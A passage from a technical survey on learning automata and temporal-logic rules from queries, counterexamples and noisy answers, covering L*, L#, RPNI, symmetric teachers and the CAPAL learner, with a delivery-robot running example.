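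The maximum of *nk*^(*h*+1) queries can fall to *nk*^(*h*+1) − (*n* − 1)*k*^*h*, because a history that passes through several known states can count for more than one of them. For the delivery robot, *h* = 1 is enough. The learner needs 21 histories if the owner watches each one and says after every event whether stopping there would be acceptable, compared with 31 questions if the owner gives one verdict per history.

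A lookahead of two events is enough for more than two thirds of the 46 network protocols and bank cards that Kruger and colleagues studied. On 33 of these systems, L# with this lookahead generally needed fewer queries than ordinary L# combined with conformance testing. The number of queries grows exponentially with the lookahead *h*, so they consider values above three infeasible in most cases.

A person's verdict on a whole history can reveal much less about the current state than the outputs of these systems do. In the earlier example, an owner wants a robot to do five chores in any order. The shortest sequence that separates the robot's state before any chores from its state after the laundry consists of the other four chores, so *h* = 4. With 32 states and five events, the bound is 100,000 queries.

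With a lookahead of two, the learner would ask the owner about all 156 histories of up to three events. The owner would reject every one because no history that short can include five chores. The learner would then wrongly conclude that nothing is acceptable and stop.

More informative answers would avoid this problem. Kruger and colleagues suggest that designers could make systems easier to learn by including an input that reports the current state. Similarly, an owner could name the chores that are still missing, which would immediately distinguish any two states.

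### Comparing rival rules

Siu and colleagues recommend letting people choose between several rules and showing example behaviour alongside each one. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could look for edge cases to show people. The learner that Roy and Huang published in November 2026 combines these ideas. Software compares the rules, and the person only judges histories on which two rules disagree. It works as follows:

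1. The learner asks about a few histories, usually ten random ones.
2. It lists all LTLf formulas up to a certain size that agree with the answers, starting with the smallest. These formulas are the version space, and the smallest becomes the hypothesis.
3. It takes another formula from the list, a rival, and looks for a history on which the rival and the hypothesis disagree. If there is none, the two formulas mean the same thing, and the learner discards the rival without asking a question.
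4. If there is such a history, the learner asks the person about it. The answer must contradict either the hypothesis or the rival. The learner removes every formula that the answer contradicts, and if the hypothesis is one of them, the rival replaces it.
5. The learner repeats steps 3 and 4 until no remaining formula disagrees with the hypothesis. It then moves on to larger formulas, up to a fixed limit.

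To find a disagreement, the learner tracks what each formula still requires after each event. It tries shorter histories first and stops when it finds one that only one of the two formulas accepts.

In one run on the delivery example, the hypothesis was that every pickup is followed by a later delivery, and the rival was the correct formula. The learner found that the two disagreed on *ppd*, and the simulated owner only had to reject that history. With L\*, the owner had to find this counterexample by inspecting the hypothesis. With a hint from the simulated owner, the run took 16 membership queries in total.

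In the worst case, each answer eliminates only one meaning, as with the secret code. If the formulas in the class have |H/≡| distinct meanings, the learner may need |H/≡| − 1 queries after the initial ones. If every query halved the remaining formulas, about log₂ |H| queries would be enough, where |H| is the total number of formulas. The largest searches generated 5.1 million candidates, so halving would take 23 queries. The worst case would take more than five million if all the candidates had different meanings.

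In tests with a simulated teacher, the learner stayed close to the ideal. Roy and Huang ran it five times on each of 36 benchmark formulas, with different random choices each time. Twenty of the formulas allowed any sequence of events, and the other 16 belonged to simulated environments. When the learner compared its hypothesis with every rival, it found a correct formula in all 180 runs. It needed an average of 16.2 queries when any sequence was possible and 12.5 in the environments, including the ten initial queries.

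The table shows the results by formula size when any sequence was possible. The last column gives the number of perfectly even splits needed to narrow all the generated formulas down to one.

| Formula size (nodes) | Formulas generated, average | Queries, average | Queries, range | log₂ of formulas generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 10.6 | 10–13 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 11.4 | 10–13 | 10.0 |
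| 5 | 55,800 | 15.7 | 10–20 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 536,000 | 18.6 | 14–22 | 19.0 |
| 7 | 3,944,000 | 20.9 | 13–32 | 21.9 |

The numbers are low partly because a history that separates two formulas usually separates many others too. Limiting formula size also keeps them low, because a formula that accepts only one secret code of ten presses would be much larger than any in the benchmarks.

Stopping early saves the person little time. Roy and Huang also tried comparing the hypothesis with only three rivals at a time and stopping if none of them led to a question. This saved at most 3.8 queries on average. But depending on the order in which it considered rivals, this version found a correct formula in 64 to 100 of 100 runs with unrestricted sequences and 40 to 64 of 80 runs in the environments. Often the three rivals were other ways of writing the hypothesis.

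### Limits of the comparison method

A learner cannot distinguish between rules that differ only on histories that are impossible in its environment. In the taxi environment, "the passenger is eventually delivered" and "the passenger is picked up and later delivered" are equivalent because the taxi cannot deliver a passenger it has not picked up. Having fewer rules to distinguish makes learning faster, but the learned rule may be wrong in another environment. A robot that learned its owner's wishes in one house might need to ask more questions in a new one.

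The method also depends on knowing roughly how large the correct formula is. In Roy and Huang's experiments, the learner searched formulas up to one node larger than the target, which assumes that the target's size is known to within one node. If the limit is too low, the correct formula is not among the candidates. The learner then reports failure if no candidate fits the answers, but if a wrong formula fits them all, the learner may return it without warning.

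Setting a generous limit takes a lot of time and memory. With formulas of up to nine nodes, a single run generated 31.4 million candidates, took 70 seconds and used 3.4 gigabytes of memory. The formula for ten chores in any order has 29 nodes, far above that limit.

The simulated teacher never made a mistake, but a person might, and one wrong answer would remove the correct formula from the list. Roy and Huang suggest a study with human users and noisy answers as future work.

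### Hints in ordinary language

Roy and Huang's learner can ask for explanations at two levels of detail. The owner first names the type of problem with a history, such as an unfinished task, and can then state the requirement, for instance that every pickup must be followed by a delivery. Roy and Huang assume that something else, such as a language model, has correctly translated this answer into a formula. In the delivery example, this hint reduced queries from 20 to 16.

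The learner can use a hint to rank rival formulas, which changes only the order in which it considers them. It can also use the hint to prune the search, considering only formulas that fit the hint unless none of them agrees with the answers.

Correct hints about the type of problem saved almost no queries when the learner used them for ranking. When it used them for pruning, the average number of queries fell from 16.2 to 14.6 with unrestricted sequences and from 12.5 to 10.5 in the environments. Stating a requirement saved about two queries on the targets that had such a hint.

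Pruning is also much riskier than ranking if the hint is wrong. With incorrect hints about the type of problem, a learner that compared all rivals still found a correct formula in every run if it used the hints for ranking. If it used them for pruning, it succeeded in only 74 of 100 runs with unrestricted sequences and 43 of 80 in the environments. When it pruned using an incorrectly stated requirement, it succeeded in 58 of 100 runs. Pruning saves about two questions, so it seems worthwhile only when the hint is very reliable.

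Some of these failures would not matter to an owner, however. In one case, the target required the last event to be *a* but also accepted the empty history. The hint that *a* must happen at some point was wrong only because of that exception, and the formula the learner returned was wrong only about the empty history.

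## How the choice of counterexample changes the count

An owner who rejects a hypothesis usually has infinitely many counterexamples to choose from. The bounds for L\* and its successors hold for any choice, however unhelpful. A learner that can assume something about how the owner chooses may need far fewer hypotheses, especially if it cannot ask membership queries.

### Five ways to choose

In the delivery example, L\* first proposed the rule that a delivery must follow every pickup at some point. This wrongly allows the robot to carry two items. The owner could choose a counterexample in several ways:

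- The shortest is *ppd*. No other history of up to three events exposes the mistake.
- A random counterexample comes from a probability distribution over histories, restricted to those that the hypothesis misjudges.
- The first that comes to mind might be what the robot did yesterday. Suppose it made ten ordinary trips of the form *pod*, then did *ppd*, then made five more ordinary trips followed by two *o*'s. That history has fifty events.
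- A padded counterexample contains many events, perhaps thousands, that have nothing to do with the mistake.
- An adversary chooses whatever leaves the learner with the most work.

### What a long counterexample costs

The fifty-event history contains the same fault as *ppd*, but it can require many more queries. Angluin's original algorithm adds every beginning of the counterexample to the table as a row. *Optimizing Automata Learning via Monads* (2017) describes a variant by Maler and Pnueli that adds every ending as a column, which makes consistency checks unnecessary. Rivest and Schapire's search finds a single ending to add.

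| What the learner adds | Table entries after *ppd* | Table entries after the fifty-event history |
|---|---|---|
| Every beginning | 26 | 308 |
| Every ending | 40 | 510 |
| One ending, found by search | 20 | 20, plus the search |

According to *Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences*, a search through *m* events takes at most 2 + log₂ *m* queries, which is fewer than eight for fifty events. Here five queries locate the second pickup, at event 32. But the ending after it has 18 events, and the learner has to try that ending on every row. In total the learner asks 23 queries containing 273 events, compared with 16 queries containing 37 events when the owner returns *ppd*. It can avoid most of the extra events by shortening the ending to *d*, as TTT does.

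Learners do not always remove all the unnecessary inputs from a counterexample. Kruger describes a coffee machine that accepts three one-euro coins and returns a fourth. Inserting four coins is enough to refute the hypothesis that the machine never produces output. A teacher might instead return 17 inputs, with many resets and premature presses of the coffee button. L# shortens this to seven inputs, three of which are still useless presses.

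The search also needs the owner to answer every question. *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher (Technical Report)* points out that if some answers are missing, the learner may not be able to identify where the verdict changes. Learners then go back to adding all the beginnings or all the endings of the counterexample.

If the owner answers membership queries, even the worst counterexamples add only a few questions each, along with more reading. The choice of counterexample matters much more when the owner responds only to whole hypotheses.

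### Shortest counterexamples

According to Parekh and Honavar's *Learning DFA from Simple Examples* (2001), the shortest counterexample never has more than 2*n* − 1 events. *Learning Deterministic One-Counter Automata in Polynomial Time* (2025) notes that if the teacher always returns the shortest counterexample, the running time of L\* is polynomial in the size of the automaton alone.

For ten states and three events, this limits counterexamples to 19 events. The maximum number of membership queries for the table version of L\* is then 355, only slightly below the 373 for counterexamples of 100 events. The maximum number of events to read falls much further, from 40,657 to 9,940.

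Smallest counterexamples can replace membership queries. The smallest counterexample is the one that comes first when histories are ordered by length and then alphabetically. Birkendorf, Böker and Simon (2000) proved in *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata from Smallest Counterexamples* that fewer than *kn*² of them are enough to efficiently learn a DFA with *n* states and *k* events. An earlier method by Ibarra and Jiang needed *kn*³. For ten states and three events, the earlier method needed 3,000 counterexamples and the newer one needs fewer than 300.

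If all histories have the same length, about *kn* log *n* smallest counterexamples are enough. Birkendorf and colleagues also showed that no learner can reduce this number by much more than a factor of four.

Angluin's negative result for equivalence queries does not apply here because her adversary could return any counterexample. A smallest counterexample gives the learner much more information, since it also confirms that the hypothesis is right about every earlier history. The list has 37 histories before *ppd*, so returning *ppd* gives the learner the correct verdict on 38 histories. However, the owner has to be sure that the hypothesis judges all 37 correctly, which shifts much of the work from the learner's questions to the owner's search.

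### Random counterexamples

Angluin and Dohrn (2017), in *The Power of Random Counterexamples*, studied a teacher who draws counterexamples from a known probability distribution. Their learner proposes only hypotheses from a class of *N* candidates, and it identifies any member of the class after at most log₂ *N* hypotheses in expectation. When an adversary chooses the counterexamples, a learner with the same restriction may need a number of hypotheses proportional to *N*.

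*Simple and Fast Algorithms for Interactive Machine Learning with Random Counter-examples* (2018) analyses a simpler learner that makes random choices. Suppose the learner's hypothesis and the owner's intent are both random remaining candidates. The owner returns a history on which the two disagree, which eliminates every candidate that agrees with the hypothesis on that history. If the hypothesis and the intent were swapped, the same history would eliminate all the other candidates instead. The two cases are equally likely, so each counterexample eliminates at least half of the candidates on average.

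The number of hypotheses does not measure the time it takes to find a counterexample. If a hypothesis misjudges one in 10,000 random histories, an owner who samples them must check 10,000 on average to find a mistake.

### Symmetric teachers

Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*, found a condition that covers both shortest and random counterexamples. Let CE(*h*, *c*) be the history that a teacher returns when the learner proposes *h* and the true intent is *c*, or the probability distribution over such histories if the teacher chooses at random. The teacher's method is a symmetric counterexample generator if, after any sequence of earlier hypotheses,

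CE(*h*, *c*) = CE(*c*, *h*).

In the delivery example, the learner proposed the rule that allows several pickups, and the owner, who wanted one item at a time, returned *ppd*. Now suppose the owner doesn't mind several pickups and the learner proposes one item at a time. If the owner is a symmetric teacher, they must again return *ppd*, which is now an acceptable history that the hypothesis rejects.

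Any teacher who checks histories in a fixed order and returns the first one on which *h* and *c* disagree is symmetric, because that history is the same whichever of them is the hypothesis. The teacher returns a shortest counterexample if the order is by length, and a random one if the teacher draws the order at random.

Braverman and colleagues illustrate the difference this makes with a class like the secret codes, where each candidate accepts exactly one of *N* histories. The learner must propose a specific code each time, so an adversary can return that code as the counterexample and force *N* − 1 hypotheses.

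If the teacher chooses uniformly at random among the valid counterexamples, the learner needs at most three hypotheses on average, including the final correct one. A wrong hypothesis and the true intent disagree about only two histories, the proposed code and the true one, so each counterexample has a 50% chance of revealing the true code.

If some codes are more likely than others, the learner should propose the least likely remaining code. The counterexample is then at least as likely to be the true code as the proposed one. If the teacher returns the first disagreement in a list, the learner should propose the last code on the list, because any counterexample will then be the true code. A learner that started at the top of the list would eliminate only one code at a time. The learner therefore has to know how the teacher chooses, and Braverman and colleagues assume it does.

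Their main theorem concerns any finite class with Littlestone dimension *d*. Against any symmetric teacher, some learner needs at most 2*d* + 1 hypotheses on average, all from the class itself. There is also a symmetric teacher against whom every learner needs at least *d*/2 on average. The number of hypotheses needed is therefore proportional to *d*, written Θ(*d*).

The upper bound follows from three steps:

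1. Take a history about which *h* and *c* disagree, and divide the remaining candidates by their verdict on it. As before, the two groups cannot both have dimension *d*.
2. Suppose the learner and an opponent who picks the intent both choose at random, with the same probabilities. By symmetry, swapping *h* and *c* does not change which history the teacher returns. The chance that the dimension stays the same is therefore at most one half.
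3. John von Neumann's minimax theorem, a result about two-player games, turns this into a single random strategy for the learner that does equally well against every possible intent.

Each hypothesis thus has at least a 50% chance of lowering the dimension. Getting from *d* to zero takes at most 2*d* hypotheses on average, and the last one is correct.

The argument fails for infinite classes. If codes can have any length, the list has no last code, and the true code may be much further down than any code the learner proposes. Chase, Freitag and Lev Reyzin, in *Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression* (2023), showed that a bound of order *d*, up to logarithmic factors, holds again if the intent also comes from a probability distribution. The bound is then an average over intents, so the learner may need many more queries for an owner who wants something very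 unusual.

### Learning *n*-state automata from hypotheses alone

The class of all DFAs is infinite, but only finitely many have at most *n* states. The Littlestone dimension of this class is at most log₂ *N*, which grows roughly as *kn* log *n*. A learner that knows *n*, or an upper limit on it, can therefore do without membership queries if the teacher is symmetric. The table shows how many hypotheses are enough under three assumptions:

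| States (*n*) | Events (*k*) | Random counterexamples, average | Any symmetric teacher, average | Smallest counterexamples, fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 33 | 27 |
| 10 | 3 | 91 | 183 | 300 |
| 10 | 10 | 324 | 647 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 3 | 223 | 445 | 1,200 |

The smallest-counterexample figures are higher in the larger cases partly because Birkendorf and colleagues' learner also has to run efficiently.

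These results contrast with Angluin's negative result. In her example with histories divided into 100 blocks, an adversary could force the learner to make about three trillion hypotheses. If the learner knows that the intent has this form, a symmetric teacher reduces the average to at most 1,329 hypotheses, each with 30,002 states, as many as the intent has.

The adversary in that example is not symmetric. Whenever the learner proposes a candidate, the adversary returns a history that the hypothesis wrongly accepts and almost every other candidate rejects. A symmetric teacher would have to return the same history if the hypothesis and the intent were swapped. The learner would then find out that the intent accepts this history, which would eliminate almost every other candidate.

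A learner that proposes few hypotheses may still need a lot of computation. For ten states and three events, the learner of Braverman and colleagues may have to solve a game with up to 2^91 moves for each player. Like Chase and Freitag's learner, it also has to compute the Littlestone dimension of large sets of automata. *Query Learning of Advice and Nominal Automata* (2024) warns that its own bounds, which also rest on such dimensions, give no guarantee about computing time.

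A cleverer algorithm is unlikely to solve this problem in general. Parekh and Honavar cite a result by Kearns and Valiant that an efficient method for learning DFAs from random labelled histories could break the RSA cryptosystem. Anyone with a supply of such histories can produce random counterexamples by drawing histories until the hypothesis mislabels one. So if RSA is secure, no learner can be efficient for every distribution of random counterexamples. The problem is easier when the candidates fit in a computer's memory, as with the few million formulas in Roy and Huang's largest searches, because it is then easy to pick one at random.

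### Teachers who choose examples to help

An owner who knows how the learner works can sometimes teach an intention without answering any questions. Suppose the owner requires some subset of ten chores, and the learner assumes that every chore in the owner's example is required. One acceptable history with only the required chores then identifies the intention, whereas a learner that asks questions needs ten questions. But if the owner includes an optional chore in the example, the learner will treat it as required.

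A teaching set is a set of labelled examples that singles out one candidate in a class. A characteristic sample is similar but specific to a learning algorithm. Angluin, Fisman and Shoval (2022), in *Polynomial Identification of ω-Automata*, define it as a set of labelled histories from which the algorithm finds the right language, even if someone adds other correctly labelled histories. They note that software can compute a characteristic sample from a DFA in polynomial time.

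RPNI (Regular Positive and Negative Inference) is the standard algorithm for learning from such samples. It arranges the accepted histories in a tree and tries to merge the tree's states one by one, keeping each merge unless the resulting automaton accepts a history that the teacher has labelled unacceptable. *Passive Learning of Regular Data Languages in Polynomial Time and Data* notes that RPNI has a characteristic sample of polynomial size for every regular language.

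Parekh and Honavar give two conditions for a sample to be characteristic. It must contain accepted histories that cover every state and transition from which acceptance is still possible. It must also contain histories that separate different states. For the delivery robot, seven histories are enough:

- Acceptable: the empty history, *d*, *o*, *pd* and *pod*.
- Unacceptable: *p* and *po*.

RPNI merges *d* and *o* with the start state. It cannot merge *p* with the start state, because the owner accepts the empty history and rejects *p*. It then merges *pd* with the start state and *po* with *p*. The resulting automaton has two states, empty-handed and carrying, with no transition for a pickup while carrying. It is correct because RPNI treats a missing transition as a rejection.

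None of the seven histories contains a second pickup, but the sample works because RPNI forbids whatever no accepted history supports. A learner that allowed everything by default would need an example such as *ppd*. The owner therefore has to know both the automaton and the learner's assumptions to choose these examples, while L\* can work with an owner who knows neither.

DFAs are easier to learn from characteristic sets than some other representations of languages. In *Characteristic Sets for Polynomial Grammatical Inference*, de la Higuera proved that characteristic sets match Goldman and Mathias's definition of teachability. He also proved that no algorithm can learn nondeterministic automata or context-free grammars from polynomial time and data in this sense.

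A sufficiently helpful teacher could also cheat by encoding the whole automaton in an example, a risk that Parekh and Honavar discuss. For three states and three events, there are at most 78,732 possible intentions and 177,147 histories of eleven events. If teacher and learner agreed on a numbering in advance, a single history could identify the intention, whether or not the owner would accept that history. Requiring that extra examples do no harm makes this more difficult, because the learner would not know which history was the code.

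### What a person who notices a fault would report

In practice, counterexamples are often long. Kruger observes that engineers frequently take them from execution logs, so they are rarely as short as they could be. An owner's report of what the robot did yesterday is likely to be longer than necessary too. This is a small problem if the learner can make membership queries, because it can find the relevant part of a fifty-event history with a handful of questions.

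In the study by Hurley and colleagues, about a third of the paths that participants drew without a software check broke the rule. People who find it hard to produce a valid example are unlikely to find the smallest one reliably or to draw one at random from a known distribution.

Symmetry is a weaker assumption, but it also seems doubtful for an owner who watches a robot. The robot does only what its hypothesis allows, so the owner can see it do something unacceptable but can't see which acceptable things it has ruled out. If the hypothesis excluded any *o* between a pickup and a delivery, the robot would take every item straight to its destination, and the owner might never have a reason to complain.

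With the secret code, an owner who objects only to what the robot does has the same effect as the adversary, even without trying to be difficult. Each time the robot enters a wrong code, the owner's objection eliminates only that code, so learning a code of ten presses could take 1,023 objections.

Braverman and colleagues motivate their model with users who flag responses from a language model, but they present no data on which faults users report. Symmetry is more plausible there than for the robot because users choose the prompts and can see a needless refusal as well as a harmful answer. But a flag may indicate only that the response is wrong. In that case, with *r* possible responses instead of two verdicts, the upper bound rises to the order of *d* · *r* log *r*.

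The robot can use membership queries to find faults that the owner never sees. If its hypothesis forbids *o* during a delivery, it can ask whether *pod* is acceptable, without waiting for the owner to notice that it never does *pod*.

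## Wrong, missing and inconsistent answers

L\* and its successors treat every answer to a membership query as certain, so one mistake by the owner can add states to the learned automaton that the target does not have. A learner's ability to recover from such mistakes depends on whether the owner would answer differently if asked again, and on whether the errors follow a pattern.

### How one wrong answer creates a false state

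The delivery robot's owner doesn't mind a delivery with empty hands, so *pdd* is acceptable. Suppose the owner says "no" when L\* asks about it and answers everything else correctly. In the final table of the earlier example, the row for *pd* would then read "yes, no" instead of "yes, yes". No beginning in the upper part has that row, so the learner adds a state. After five more questions, it proposes this automaton:

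| State | Next event *p* | Next event *d* | Next event *o* | Acceptable if the history ends here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty-handed (start) | Carrying | Empty-handed | Empty-handed | Yes |
| Carrying | Spoiled | Just delivered | Carrying | No |
| Just delivered | Carrying | Carrying | Empty-handed | Yes |
| Spoiled | Spoiled | Spoiled | Spoiled | No |

From the start, *d* leads back to empty-handed, because the owner correctly accepted both *d* and *dd*.

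The hypothesis should not have a separate "just delivered" state, since a robot that has just delivered is empty-handed. The hypothesis treats a second delivery straight after the first as a pickup, so it rejects *podd*, *opdd* and infinitely many other acceptable histories, although the owner gave only one wrong answer.

The next counterexample can make things worse. If the owner returns *podd*, Rivest and Schapire's search compares the correct answer for *podd* with the stored wrong answer for *pdd*. The learner then treats *p* and *po* as leading to different states and adds a fifth state. If the owner returns *pdd*, the search fails because the stored "no" matches the hypothesis and the verdict never changes along the history.

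An automaton that rejected *pdd* but otherwise matched the owner's intention would need seven states instead of three, because it would have to recognise that exceptional history event by event.

### Errors that vary from one answer to the next

The easiest errors to repair are slips the owner would probably not repeat. Sakakibara's *On learning from queries and counterexamples in the presence of noise* (1991) assumes that each answer is wrong with some probability, independently of the others. The learner can then repeat each question, take the majority answer, and run any existing algorithm on the results.

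Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, gives the number of repetitions. Let η be the error rate, below one half, and *r* the number of repetitions. The majority is wrong only if at least half of the answers are wrong, so the proportion of wrong answers must exceed its expected value by at least ½ − η. The probability of this is at most

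*e*^(−2*r*(½ − η)²).

If the learner has *Q* different questions and accepts a total risk δ of getting any of them wrong, each may have a risk of δ/*Q*. This gives

*r* ≥ ln(*Q*/δ) / (2(½ − η)²).

For 100 questions and 95% confidence, the numbers are:

| Error rate | Repetitions per question | Answers in total | Time at ten seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16 | 1,600 | 4 hours |
| 10% | 24 | 2,400 | 7 hours |
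| 20% | 43 | 4,300 | 12 hours |
| 30% | 96 | 9,600 | 27 hours |
| 40% | 381 | 38,100 | 106 hours |

The inequality overestimates how many repetitions are needed. At a 10% error rate, an exact calculation shows that 11 are enough. Some repetition is still necessary, because an owner with that error rate has only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of answering 100 questions correctly the first time.

A learner can also accept some wrong answers and correct them later. In *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning*, Ferreira, Henry and colleagues (2023) place a program called the Reviser between the learner and the system. The Reviser stores all the answers in a tree. When a new answer contradicts an old one, the Reviser updates the tree and restarts the learner, which rebuilds its hypothesis from the stored answers without repeating the questions. The Reviser can keep either the most recent answer or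 the most frequent one.

Ferreira and colleagues tested this on 36 models of real systems with 4 to 66 states. Learning succeeded in 95.5% of runs, compared with 79.5% for ordinary learners that relied on repetition and voting. Much of the gain came from needing fewer repetitions. The paper gives the chance of corrupting each symbol as 0.01 to 0.1 in one place and 0.01% to 0.1% in another, so it is unclear how much noise the learners withstood.

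The usual ranking of algorithms also did not hold in these experiments. L#, TTT, Kearns and Vazirani's algorithm and L\* each did best in some settings, with no clear pattern. Tests that replaced equivalence queries made up about two thirds of the total, and luck in those tests affected the results more than the differences between learners did.

### Random errors that persist

Repeating a question doesn't help if the owner gives the same wrong answer every time. Angluin and Slonim make this point in *Randomly Fallible Teachers* about teachers who don't know the answer and still won't know it when asked again. With persistent errors, the learner has to check an answer against the answers to related questions.

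*Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes an algorithm by Ron and Rubinfeld that does this for DFAs. It assumes that the verdict on each history was flipped at random with the same probability η and never changes afterwards. The algorithm works for any fixed η below one half.

The idea is to compare two beginnings on many continuations. If both lead to the same state, the true verdicts always agree, and the owner's answers differ only when exactly one of the two is wrong. This happens with probability 2η(1 − η). If the beginnings lead to different states, and a fraction *D* of the continuations separates them, the answers differ at the higher rate of

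2η(1 − η) + (1 − 2η)² *D*.

With enough continuations, the learner can tell the two rates apart. It can then group beginnings by state and correct individual errors by taking the majority verdict in each group.

Telling two states apart can take many questions when some answers are wrong. For the delivery robot, the correct answers for the carrying and spoiled states differ on 11.5% of random ten-event continuations. If 10% of answers are wrong, two answers for the same state differ 18% of the time, and answers for these two states differ 25% of the time. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,115 continuations are enough to distinguish the two rates with 95% confidence. Each continuation takes two questions, so a single comparison takes 2,230 questions, which could take a person more than six hours.

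Ron and Rubinfeld's algorithm runs in polynomial time and uses only membership queries. With high probability, its hypothesis is wrong on at most a small fraction of the histories of a given length, and the user chooses that fraction. This guarantee is weak for some intentions. About 95% of random 20-event histories are unacceptable to the delivery robot's owner, because a robot acting at random soon picks up a second item. A hypothesis that rejects every history would therefore have an error rate below 5%.

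### A limited number of errors in the worst places

Angluin and colleagues also consider an adversary who chooses which histories receive wrong answers. The answers are persistent, but counterexamples are always genuine. A budget *B* limits the number of histories with wrong answers plus the total number of events in them, so one wrong answer about *pdd* uses four units.

Their method, LearnAnyway, works with any ordinary learner for DFAs:

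1. Run the learner as usual, and store every counterexample with its correct verdict.
2. Before asking a membership query, check whether the history is among the stored counterexamples. If it is, use that verdict instead of asking.
3. If a new counterexample contradicts an earlier answer, discard all the answers except the counterexamples and start again.

Each restart permanently corrects one wrong answer, so there are at most *B* restarts. The learner also cannot run for long without finding an error. Until it finds one, all its information fits a set that differs from the owner's intention on only a few histories. A DFA for that set needs at most *n* + *B* states, because each prefix of those histories adds at most one state. Once the learner proposes this DFA, the only possible counterexamples are those histories.

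In the delivery example, *n* + *B* = 7, which is the number of states needed to treat *pdd* as an exception. The learner makes at most seven equivalence queries before it discovers the error and at most three afterwards. Without the error, three would have been enough. With 20 states and ten wrong answers about 20-event histories, *B* = 210. The learner might restart ten times and build automata with up to 230 states.

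### "I don't know"

An owner who is unsure of an answer can do less harm by saying so. Any learner that can handle wrong answers can also handle missing ones, because it can guess them. LearnAnyway therefore also works for DFAs when some answers are missing.

Angluin and colleagues give another method that works for any class of intentions. Whenever an answer is missing, the learner splits into two copies, one for each possible verdict. If *q* queries are enough with complete answers, then

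2^*u* (*q* − *u* + 1) + *u* − 1

are enough with *u* missing ones. For *q* = 100, this is 3,076 queries with five missing answers and 93,193 with ten. For some classes, exponential growth of this kind is unavoidable.

Missing answers add far fewer queries when doing more than required never makes an acceptable result unacceptable. Angluin and Slonim studied rules of this kind that list alternative combinations of requirements, such as "do the laundry and the dishes, or else the ironing". Their learner starts from an acceptable set of chores and removes them one at a time. If the owner doesn't know whether a smaller set is acceptable, the learner tries removing more. A "yes" to an even smaller set implies that the uncertain one was acceptable too. With *c* chores and *a* alternatives, the expected number of queries is on the order of *ac*², even if half the membership answers are missing at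 random.

Sometimes an owner doesn't know because there is no right answer. Angluin and colleagues define a looser standard of success for these cases, under which the final hypothesis may classify the "don't know" histories either way. They also mention work by Frazier and others in which the learner must reproduce the teacher's uncertainty, sorting histories into acceptable, unacceptable and unknown. This approach would suit a robot that should ask before doing anything its owner is unsure about.

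### What L\* does with noise it cannot detect

The learners above either know about the errors or receive correct counterexamples. In *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2024) tested a learner that does neither. They used Kearns and Vazirani's version of the algorithm and replaced equivalence queries with random histories labelled by the same noisy source. The original automata were random, with 20 to 60 states, and the random histories averaged 99 events.

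They measured success by information gain, which is the noisy source's error rate divided by the learned automaton's error rate. A gain above one means that learning removed some of the noise. When the source flipped verdicts at random, the results were:

| Verdicts flipped | Histories the learned automaton misjudged | Average information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | 0.07 |
| 0.5% | 4.4% | 0.11 |
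| 0.25% | 0.33% | 0.75 |
| 0.15% | 0.03% | 5.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.006% | 15.8 |

At noise rates below about 0.25%, the algorithm filtered out most of the noise. Above that, it added errors, and at 1% the learned automaton was wrong more than ten times as often as the source. It also contained false states. In a related experiment, the learned automata had an average of 183 states at 1% noise and 67 at 0.1%.

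Ye and colleagues tried three other kinds of noise:

- **Changed events.** The source sometimes misread an event before judging the history. The pattern was similar, with a gain of 39.5 when this affected fewer than 0.1% of verdicts and 0.3 or less when it affected more than 0.2%.
- **A second rule.** The source also accepted histories for which a running count ended at zero or below. The gain was between 0.48 and 0.72 at every noise level, so learning never helped.
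- **Random exceptions after a forbidden start.** The source accepted about half of the histories that began with a certain forbidden sequence. The results were slightly closer to an automaton that rejected all of these histories than to one that accepted them all.

The second rule caused trouble even when it affected only 0.01% to 0.05% of verdicts. It has a structure, so the algorithm learns an approximation of it along with the original rule. Random errors contain no rule for an automaton to capture. Ye and colleagues support this explanation with a proof that randomly flipping verdicts almost certainly produces a set of histories that no computer program could list.

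### CAPAL

Chen and colleagues published CAPAL in 2026 as a learner for settings where a language model answers the membership queries. It combines Ron and Rubinfeld's kind of comparison with correct counterexamples. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini 30 times whether each of several binary numbers was divisible by three, and the model was wrong more than half the time on some of them. For those numbers, taking a majority vote makes a wrong answer more likely.

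CAPAL works as follows:

1. It estimates the error rate η from a small number of questions and calculates the noise floor, 2η(1 − η). This is how often answers for the same state should differ.
2. To compare two beginnings, it looks at the answers for *s* continuations. It treats the beginnings as the same state if the proportion of differing answers is no more than the noise floor plus a tolerance. The tolerance is √(ln(2/α)/(2*s*)), up to a fixed cap, where α is the accepted risk of separating two beginnings that belong together.
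3. It groups beginnings into states and checks that each event leads from each state to a single state. If an event leads to two different states, it finds a continuation that separates them in a discrimination tree and adds the event followed by that continuation to its tests.
4. It builds a hypothesis. A state is accepting or rejecting according to any counterexample that leads to it, or otherwise according to the majority of answers.
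5. It makes an equivalence query. If a counterexample shows that a transition is wrong, CAPAL adds a continuation. If only a verdict is wrong, it corrects the verdict and asks nothing more unless the same counterexample comes back.

In one run, the target was the set of histories with an even number of *a*'s, and the error rate was 10%. The teacher wrongly accepted the history *a*, so CAPAL's first hypothesis had the right two states but accepted in both. The counterexample *a* corrected that answer, and the second hypothesis was right.

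That run used a threshold of 30% and began with eight continuations. In the delivery example, a wrong answer about *pdd* would make *pd* differ from the empty history on one continuation in eight, or 12.5%. CAPAL would ignore the difference and avoid the false state. But if the eight continuations were the empty one, *p*, *d*, *o*, *pp*, *pd*, *po* and *dp*, the carrying and spoiled states would also differ on only one, *d*, and CAPAL would ignore this real difference too.

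Eight continuations are also too few to show with much confidence whether two beginnings lead to the same state. At a 10% error rate, two beginnings that do lead to the same state have about a 16% chance of differing on three or more of the eight, which is enough for CAPAL to wrongly separate them.

### What CAPAL guarantees

In the appendix, Chen and colleagues prove that CAPAL finds the exact automaton with high probability, using O(*n*) equivalence queries and

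O(*kn*²ρ + *nm*) + O(*sknρ*)

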